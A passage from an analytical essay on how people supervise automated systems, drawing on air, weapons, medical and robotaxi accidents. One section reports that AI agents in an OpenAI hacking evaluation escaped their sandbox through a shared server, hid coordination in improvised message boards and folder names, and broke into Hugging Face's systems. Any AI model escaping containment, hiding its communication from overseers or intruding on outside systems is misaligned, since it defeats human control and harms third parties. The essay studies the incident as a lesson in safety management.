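Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different objection in 2004. They called complacency a folk model, an everyday notion that seems to explain a behavior but only renames it. An investigator might say that the supervisors at Buncefield failed to watch the tank because they were complacent, then cite that failure as evidence of their complacency. No observation could refute such an account. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break broad terms such as complacency down into specific, measurable processes.

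Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, arguing that a large body of experiments supports the concept of complacency and related concepts such as trust and mental workload. Researchers can measure these separately from the outcome, for example by tracking eye movements, and can use them to predict performance. The concepts also help diagnose problems, because an operator who trusts an aid too much needs a different remedy from one who has too much to do.

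The reply answers the charge of circularity when researchers measure monitoring directly. Before anything goes wrong, an experimenter can record that someone has stopped checking a gauge, and then test whether that person misses the next failure. Accident investigators rarely have such a record. When they infer complacency from the accident itself, Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies.

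Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that terms such as "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make these errors, and so lead to remedies that do not work. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, but these do not address every cause. Telling the supervisors at Buncefield to be more vigilant, for example, would not have given them a second screen or a direct reading of the flow from the pipeline.

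### Which experiments meet the objection

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed that people detected fewer failures when the automated routine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This is a real effect of automation on performance, but the study compared one group with another, not with a standard for how often people should have looked, as Moray and Inagaki require.

Skitka's comparison with unaided students has the same weakness, since people without an aid have more reason to look. The aided students' steering did not improve significantly, and they reported making as much effort as the unaided group. Both results count against the idea that the aided students had simply put their attention to better use, although noise in the steering scores could have hidden a small gain.

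The errors of commission are stronger evidence. Six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so about one check in 16 would have caught a mistake. Students did not have to watch constantly for these mistakes, because they knew from each instruction when to look and which gauge or map to check. They still followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Even here, the experimenters would have needed to set a penalty for each kind of error to prove that checking was the better choice.

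Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured directly how much people checked an automated aid's diagnosis, and could compare this with the information needed to confirm it. People checked too little to be sure the diagnosis was right, but the experiment doesn't establish that they should have checked more. If an aid is nearly always right and a fault is quickly getting worse, an operator may do better to act before verifying the diagnosis fully.

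That distinction matters less when a mistake could seriously harm someone. Suppose a program wrongly reports that a gas line is clear once in 1,000 times, and a crew can check the line in one minute. The check is worthwhile if an undetected error would be worse than losing 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, of the crew's time. A gas release that could kill someone is far worse than that, so the crew should check before opening the pipe, even without a precise model of optimal attention.

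The drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it needed to know, before it appeared, that the car might not stop for it. Looking more often would not have helped them, so Moray and Inagaki's objection does not apply to them. Their mistake also does not fit the definition of complacency as insufficient monitoring.

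## Mistakes about who or what is guarding against the hazard

The drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it understood the road situation but misunderstood the car. Supervisors need to understand both the situation and the automation, because one who is wrong about the automation can leave a known hazard unguarded.

Mode confusion is a false belief about which operating mode an automated system is in, and so about what it will do. For example, a pump room where gas can build up might have an extraction fan to clear it. In one mode, the fan's controller starts the fan whenever a sensor detects gas. In another, it keeps the fan at whatever speed somebody last chose, including zero. The power lamp on the panel glows in both modes, so a supervisor who sees it may send a colleague into the room, believing that the fan will start if gas builds up.

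Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem in airline cockpits. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) describes a mode error as taking an action that would suit one mode while the device is in another. A simple device changes mode only when its user changes it, so the user's typical error is doing the wrong thing. Aircraft automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or another pilot presses a button. Pilots then have to notice a change they did not make, and their typical error is failing to step in.

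### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers were fatally injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The crew were relying on the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. They were too high on the descent, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude. Its target altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then went into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. Its switches were still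 on, but it was no longer controlling the speed.

At 500 feet the aircraft reached the correct descent path and speed at the same time. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. It sank below the path, and the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent, which also reduced its speed. He needed more thrust, but the autothrottle did not supply it. The speed fell to 103 knots, against a target of 137. When the crew tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

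John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, analyses these last seconds as a fault in the pilot's process model. Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, lists the events that take the autothrottle out of HOLD, including the autopilot being off while both pilots have switched off their flight directors, the displays that show which way to steer. The pilot flying had asked for the flight directors off, and his colleague replied "okay" but left his own on. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and guarded the speed.

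According to Thomas, the pilot flying falsely believed that both flight directors were off, that the autothrottle would "wake up" and add thrust by itself, and that thrust was increasing or about to increase. His belief about the aircraft's thrust followed from the two about the automation. Nothing in front of him showed the state of his colleague's flight director switch, and he had no adequate way to tell whether the autothrottle would leave HOLD except by waiting to see.

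Mode confusion explains why the pilot did not push the levers forward, but not why the crew did not react sooner to the falling airspeed shown on their displays. The NTSB named both the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" and inadequate monitoring of airspeed in its probable cause, along with the mismanaged descent and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, and Boeing's inadequate description of them, as contributing factors. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, gave both explanations when he said the crew had relied too much on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

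The two failures probably reinforced each other, since a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it. The instructor should have been a safeguard against the other pilot's mistake, but also assumed that the autothrottle was maintaining speed.

The cockpit display showed the word HOLD. A pilot who knew the system thoroughly would understand that nothing was controlling the speed, but others could just as easily think the autothrottle was holding something, perhaps the speed. A message stating that the aircraft had no automatic speed control would have been harder to misread.

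### A Patriot battery in automatic mode

The Asiana crew believed a protective function was working when it was not. An operator can also believe a dangerous function is disarmed when it is ready to act. The second friendly-fire shootdown by an American Patriot battery in the 2003 Iraq war seems to have happened this way.

Patriot is an air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at an object it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. The Army wanted an automatic mode because a ballistic missile can leave the crew only seconds to decide.

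On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. American commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers in standby, which prevented them from firing. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

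Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, reconstructs the second shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). The system classified a track as a ballistic missile, and an officer in the battalion's command post told the battery to bring its launchers to ready so that they could fire if needed. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the computer fired two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire. By this account, there was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot missiles hit White's aircraft, which was flying nearby. The account rests largely on interviews, so its details are less certain than those of a crash with flight recorders.

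If Scharre's account is right, the officer's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, because someone would still have had to decide to launch. In automatic mode, standby was the only thing preventing a launch, and the order ended it. While the launchers were in standby, the battery would not have fired in either mode, so its behaviour gave nobody a reason to check which mode it was in.

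The same mistake can happen in a pump room. While an electrician has the power to a pump cut, the position of its "automatic start" switch makes no difference. But if the switch is set to automatic, the pump will start as soon as the electrician restores the power, even if the electrician meant to start it later. A crew can protect itself by checking the mode before removing the last barrier. A Patriot crew would confirm the engagement mode in a short question and answer before anyone brings the launchers to ready.

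Even a short check delays the response to a real missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered this trade-off in its 2005 review of Patriot's performance. It found that the Army had designed the system's operating rules, displays and software for heavy missile attacks, and had trained operators to trust the software. The war involved few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With some 60 Patriot units monitoring the airspace, even a very rare misclassification of a friendly aircraft was likely to happen somewhere. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

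John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its development and took part in the Army's review after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had changed the operators' job from controlling engagements to supervising a machine, but that the Army had not prepared them for it. Their training was largely routine drills, which did not teach them when the system was likely to be wrong. Hawley doubts that adding a person to an automated weapon provides meaningful control unless that person has the expertise and time to question the system.

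His argument fits the Tornado case best, because the battery crew saw a misleading classification and had about a minute to decide. In the F/A-18 case, better training on the radar's weaknesses might have made the crew more suspicious of the track, but the officer could still have been wrong about the battery's mode without checking it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

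| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Car travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
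| 1.5 | Software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

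The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take control. But the alert sounded only when the second was over, so the operator got no warning during the time she was given to act.

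A rough calculation suggests that full braking at the start of that one-second delay would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 15 mph instead of 39. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres a second, and was some 23 metres from her when the delay began. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it while the Uber system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system working, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit at less than 10 mph in the other three.

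A driver who took a second and a half to react could have stopped in time if they had noticed Herzberg about three seconds before impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and lacked an adequate way to counter their complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it removed the second.

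Uber's engineers could accept a delay in braking because they were counting on the operator. The operator could look at her phone because the car normally drove without trouble. Nobody can tell from a video what she believed about the car's braking, and she may just have neglected her job. Either way, Uber was wrong to treat her attention as a safeguard without checking it, since experiments had shown for 25 years that people monitor reliable automation poorly. The camera in the car could have shown managers how often their operators looked away, but they rarely reviewed the recordings.

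### A school bus in Austin

The newest robotaxis have nobody behind the wheel, but a person may still take part in a decision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance agents answer specific requests from a car's driving system, which can use or reject the answer. The agents do not drive the cars or continuously monitor them. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

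At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed, based on video evidence. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the agent replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

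The NTSB stresses that this account is preliminary, and it had not determined a probable cause when it released the account in March 2026. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), claims a finding the board had not made. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles "prompted" the car's question, whereas the board gives only the order of events. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the full investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early 2027. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that another regulator was examining whether Waymo's earlier recall had fixed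 the problem, but it gave no new information about the agent's answer.

Nobody has explained publicly why the agent said no. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report on the industry, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether the connection was slow. Neither seems likely to explain the answer. Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence, and those with only a foreign one work overseas, not in Michigan. The typical delay to an American centre is 150 milliseconds one way, which should hardly matter when a bus is standing still with its stop arms out, though a frozen or outdated picture could matter much more.

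The question itself may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. School bus lights also flash, so an agent who saw a single image taken between flashes might have thought they were off. That is speculation, although School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was running tests with the school district to better understand the lights and stop arms. If the NTSB publishes the agent's screen and the images on it, they should settle the matter.

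Waymo's description of the arrangement suggests that a wrong answer need not be dangerous, because the driving system can reject it. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it wrote to gave a similar assurance. Interiano (2026), writing for the self-driving truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that its system would not accept a recommendation if doing so were unsafe. Markey's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on these claims. In that incident, a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer, but one incident cannot show how often Waymo's cars reject bad advice or how other companies' vehicles behave.

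The assurance also has a logical weakness, because software can reject advice only if it has other evidence that the advice is wrong, and a car requests help when it is unsure. Suppose a car's software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a bus is loading, and agents give the wrong answer in 2 per cent of cases. After an agent answers "No", Bayes' rule gives a 16 per cent chance that the bus is loading, so the car should stay where it is. If the software had started at 50 per cent, the same answer would reduce the chance to 2 per cent, and the software would have much less reason to reject it. Waymo has not said how its software weighed the agent's answer against the flashing lights and extended arms.

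Outsiders cannot estimate the agents' error rate either, because every company refused to tell Markey's office how often its agents help. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If one ride in 20 produced a question and agents were right 99.9 per cent of the time, they would still give about 20 wrong answers a week. Most would probably be harmless, but some could concern a school bus.

### When a human check adds risk

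Adding a human check to an automated system cannot make it less safe if the person can only add caution and everything else stays the same, but people often assume this is true of any human check. If a maintenance crew opens a pipe only when a program and a supervisor both agree that it is clear of gas, a bad supervisor makes the check useless but not harmful. The crew is exposed to gas only when both are wrong, which cannot happen more often than the program is wrong.

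Designers may change the automation because they are counting on the person. Suppose an automatic braking system fails in 10 per cent of emergencies. To avoid false alarms, its designers make it brake less readily, so that it fails in 50 per cent, and they add a human operator to catch the emergencies it misses. The operator might miss emergencies at the rates found in Skitka's experiment, which were 3 per cent without an aid and 41 per cent with an aid that stayed silent.

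| Arrangement | Braking fails | Operator misses | Emergencies nobody handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original braking, no operator | 10% | | 10% |
| Original braking, operator who relies on it | 10% | 41% | 4% |
| Weakened braking, as the designers imagine it | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Weakened braking, operator who relies on it | 50% | 41% | 20.5% |

If a is the failure rate of the original automation, a′ its rate after the designers have weakened it, and h the share of those failures that the person misses, adding the person increases the risk whenever

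$$a'\,h > a$$

Here the operator has to catch at least 80 per cent of the failures to keep the risk from rising. The figures are only an illustration, since Skitka's students were watching gauges, not a road. But Uber made the same kind of exchange when it disabled Volvo's braking system and delayed its own.

A person can also add risk by giving permission. The Waymo car had already stopped, which was the safe thing to do. If it would otherwise have waited for the bus to leave, consulting the agent could only increase the danger to the children. Even an imperfect agent might have reduced the danger, though, if the car would otherwise have driven on based on its own doubtful assessment. Whether the human check helped on average depends on what the car would have done without it, which Waymo has not published.

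Two controllers are also likely to make the same mistake when they depend on the same evidence. American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine during take-off in 1979. Thomas describes how the loss damaged hydraulic lines, so that the slats, panels that help the wing produce lift at low speed, retracted on the left side. That wing would now stall below 159 knots instead of 124. The pilot followed the standard procedure for an engine failure and slowed to 153 knots. A warning light should have shown that the slats on the two wings were in different positions, and the captain's control column should have shaken to warn of a stall, but both drew their power from the missing engine. The airline had not bought the optional shaker for the first officer's column. The aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. Twelve other pilots later faced the same situation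 in a simulator, and none could prevent the crash.

The pilots were supposed to be a safeguard against a fault in the slats, but the event that caused the fault also took away the information they needed to detect it. Similarly, a remote agent who sees the road only through a car's cameras will share the software's difficulty if a camera is dirty or blocked.

Common methods of hazard analysis can overlook how operators and automated systems rely on each other. Harrington (2025) argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that engineers' methods tend to examine how components fail, while social science methods concentrate on what people do. An analyst could therefore approve a braking system because an operator is present, and a colleague could approve the operator's job because the car drives well, without either of them examining the two together. Phil Koopman,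 an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, applies the same reasoning to robotaxis in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He argues that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination.

A designer could make the combination of software and agent safer around school buses by letting the agent's answer keep the car stopped but not release it while the software still detects flashing lights or a stop arm. Some cars would then wait behind a broken-down bus or at a misread sign, blocking traffic until someone resolved the problem. The designer could also use evidence from outside the car's cameras. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that online tracking software already gives the positions of school buses, which Waymo could use to avoid them. A bus's position alone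 does not show whether children are boarding, but an agent about to answer "No" could learn from it that a school bus was on that street.

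## Declaring a hazard fixed and restarting

After an accident or a warning, someone has to decide when to restart the system. By then a crew has usually repaired whatever the investigators think went wrong. Even if the investigators are right about the cause, the repair may not remove the hazard, because the same harm can often happen in other ways.

Suppose gas collects in a pit where people work, and one of them faints. A maintenance crew finds a loose hose and fits a stronger clamp, which holds when they test it under pressure. The crew has closed one path to harm, but gas could still get in through a cracked drain or a valve that someone leaves open. To remove the hazard, the company would have to stop using the gas or move the pipework away from the pit. If it can do neither, it can fit a safeguard that works however the gas gets in, such as a detector that locks the gate.

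The pressure test also doesn't show whether the crew found the right cause. A good clamp holds whether or not the hose was leaking when the worker fainted, so a crew that was 70 per cent sure the hose was the cause before the test should still be 70 per cent sure after it.

This limits how much safety anyone can claim from a repair. Let d be the probability that the diagnosis is right, and suppose the repair removes all the risk if it is right and none if it is wrong. Then, on average,

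$$\frac{\text{risk after repair}}{\text{risk before repair}} = 1 - d$$

If d is 70 per cent, the crew can claim to have cut the risk to about 30 per cent of what it was. Better evidence about the cause would improve that figure, but better clamps would not.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because the equipment in its path absorbed so much of it. If the turntable and the beam settings did not match, a concentrated beam could hit the patient. The previous model had separate hardware to block the beam when this happened, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive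 overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from a total of only eleven machines.

The second overdose happened on 26 July 1985 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

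AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of three small switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers simulated a failed switch and found that one wrong signal could leave the position ambiguous. They changed the design so that the computer could work out the position even with one broken switch. This was an improvement, but AECL told hospitals that it had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. That claim required the company to be at least 99.999 per cent sure of its diagnosis, yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

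While AECL investigated, operators had instructions to check the turntable's position by eye before treating anyone. Once AECL had modified the machine to repair a suspected cause, they could return to normal procedures, and they gave up this direct check. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer later asked for one too, but AECL did not install it.

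AECL's claim of improved safety also affected how people interpreted the next injury. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine that AECL had modified that September. The staff looked for other causes and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the new safety devices and the improvement AECL had claimed for them. When the hospital asked AECL about the burn, the company sent two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused it and said there had apparently been no similar injuries.

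### Two overdoses in three weeks

On 21 March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during treatment. The display showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found no such fault and concluded that the machine did not seem able to give a shock. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April.

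The electrical test had been thorough, but its result should have increased concern about radiation. Suppose a physicist had first put the probability of an electric shock at 60 per cent, an overdose at 20 per cent and something else at 20 per cent. Ruling out a shock should have raised the probability of an overdose to 50 per cent. Four days after the restart, the same operator corrected the same kind of typing mistake on the same machine, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The first patient also died, five months after his treatment.

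Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then worked through the operator's keystrokes with her until they could reproduce the malfunction. If she changed the mode from X-rays to electrons and finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, the software could move the turntable for the new mode but leave the beam set for the old one.

AECL immediately had clinics remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts, so that operators could not use it to edit. The FDA objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor its dangers. AECL also planned changes to the software and hardware, and in September 1986 claimed that these would improve safety by "many orders of magnitude".

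Before AECL had installed those changes, another patient received an overdose at Yakima, on 17 January 1987. The fault lay in a different part of the software, so taping over an arrow key could not have prevented it. The software added one to a counter each time it repeated a set-up test, and it checked the turntable's position unless the counter was at zero. But the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th repetition it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April of complications related to the overdose.

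A separate position sensor might have prevented the overdose at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong place. It probably would not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable had moved correctly but the beam was too strong. A circuit that cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse protects patients in both cases because it responds to the radiation itself. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident, which is plausible because they included such a circuit.

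The older Therac-20's software contained the editing fault found at Tyler, but protective circuits separate from the software kept the beam off when the fault occurred. New students at the University of Chicago often triggered it by correcting mistakes in unusual ways, but this only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

The clinics could not have learned from trouble-free operation that a repair had worked. Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose. If a fault harms one patient in 500 and a repair does nothing, a clinic still has an 82 per cent chance of treating the next 100 patients safely. Its chance of harming none of its patients would fall to 5 per cent only after about 1,500 treatments, which would take roughly six years at Tyler's pace.

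After the second Yakima accident, an FDA official wrote that AECL's plan could be expected to correct the faults found at Tyler, but that he could not say he was as confident about the whole machine. The agency had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until August 1987. The final plan added hardware safeguards that did not depend on the software.

Leveson and Turner criticise AECL for accepting a cause without enough evidence and for assuming that correcting one error would prevent other accidents. They think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, though nobody can now prove it. If they are right, the switch repair fixed a weakness that had not caused any of the six overdoses.

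### OpenAI's decisions from May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could use an internal server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

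| Date | What staff saw or decided | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Reaching the internet through Artifactory |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | Holding administrator access to Artifactory since the previous day |
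| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, staff open an incident, find that someone has taken control of it, and shut it down | |
| 6 July | Staff bring a rebuilt server online, without the shared password and with known weak points blocked | Trying three times to reach outside addresses, and failing |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | | Reaching the public internet again, six minutes after midnight |
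| 11 to 13 July | | Breaking into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert starts the investigation that uncovers the break-in | Gaining further control of OpenAI's own systems |

These dates are in Coordinated Universal Time where the report gives the hour. The rebuilt server came online at 1:16 a.m. on 6 July, so an account in San Francisco time would date the rebuild to the evening of 5 July.

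The advice on 27 June is the hardest of these judgements to explain. The responders had already found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They may have regarded this activity as normal for a test of hacking skill, which is bound to set off security alarms, and may also have thought that the sandbox would contain the agents. But stopping one evaluation for a few days would only have lost computing time and caused some delay, and staff could have restarted it afterwards.

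Information about the agents also failed to reach everyone who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June. But when staff rebuilt the server in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. If the organisation is the controller, some of its members had received feedback that did not change what its leaders believed.

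Before the restart on 7 July, staff took the compromised server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do and reported the flaw to its developer. Rebuilding the server was a sensible remedy for the compromise, but the hazard also included agents that were good at finding security flaws, had a reason to look for them and still shared a server that was connected to the outside. Within about a day of the evaluations resuming, the agents got out through another, previously unknown flaw.

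The agents' reason to look for a way out had not changed. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of the agents had also been trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Within a day, agents had set up a new board by writing messages in folder names. In *What Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for patching one exploit while it continued to train the models. His criticism is fair with regard to the hazard, because rebuilding a server cannot undo what a model has learned. But OpenAI discovered much of what the models had learned only when it reviewed their training records afterwards.

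The three failed attempts on 6 July were weak evidence that the agents could no longer get out. They showed that some requests no longer worked, but an agent looking for a new flaw might fail many times before it succeeded. By then agents had exploited at least two flaws in Artifactory, one in late May and one in late June. At a pace of one new flaw a month, the chance of another within a week would be about 20 per cent. This estimate is crude, and the responders may not have known about both flaws, but it gives no reason to think a third was unlikely.

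Staff could have justified the restart by cutting off every route out of the test environment, including those through shared servers. OpenAI did this on 20 July, when it denied all outside access and blocked Artifactory. If some evaluations needed the server, staff could have watched its outgoing traffic closely and been ready to stop those evaluations. Instead, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the next alert. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

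OpenAI resumed the evaluations while the hazard persisted, which meets two of the three conditions for misjudging a remaining hazard. The third, that the people involved falsely believed the hazard was under control, is less certain because the company has not published what they thought on 27 June or 7 July. Some of them may have known that agents could find another way out and accepted the risk. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

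### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo decided to keep its robotaxis on the road, without extra precautions, while it changed the software to fix how they behaved around school buses. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. In one case, a student was still in the road.

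Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a car waiting for a school bus could treat itself as being in the way and drive on. According to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), Waymo reported that it had updated all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December.

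Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he believed the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". His statement, in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), included no figures for school buses. Waymo did not claim to have eliminated the problem, and it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would make further fixes if necessary (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

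The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused and had received its 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

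The word "most" could mislead here, because far more time has passed since the remedy than before it. The recall covers software in use from 20 August 2025, about 90 days before the update was complete, and the query opened almost a year after the update was complete. If the cars met the same number of school buses each day, most of the incidents would have come after the remedy even if the rate of incidents had fallen by nearly three-quarters. If Waymo's fleet grew, the rate per bus could have fallen even further.

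Waymo's reply narrows this range, though perhaps not in its favour. If there were no more incidents after March, all those that followed the November update happened within about four and a half months of it. For them to outnumber the incidents before the update, the rate in those months must have been at least two-thirds of the earlier rate. That would suggest that the November update achieved rather little and that later changes did more. This is only a possible reading, because incidents may have occurred without citations. Waymo's claim of improvement and NHTSA's doubts about the original remedy could both be justified.

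The later incidents may also have had a different cause. A car that no longer avoids obstructing a bus could still fail to recognise the bus's lights, or receive a wrong answer from a remote agent, as happened in Austin in January. Even if Waymo replayed every incident from the autumn and its updated software stopped correctly each time, these failures could remain possible. If NHTSA finds that the original fault continued, the remedy did not work, but if it finds other faults, the remedy may have worked but covered too little.

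Waymo could have gathered better evidence by keeping its driverless cars away during school hours and sending out cars with a trained driver ready to brake. Nineteen incidents in about three months is roughly one and a half a week. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of three school weeks without an incident would have been only about 1 per cent. If it had prevented four-fifths of incidents, the chance would have been about 42 per cent. A three-week trial could therefore have shown that the update helped, but showing that the problem was gone would have taken much longer.

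### Restarting on incomplete evidence

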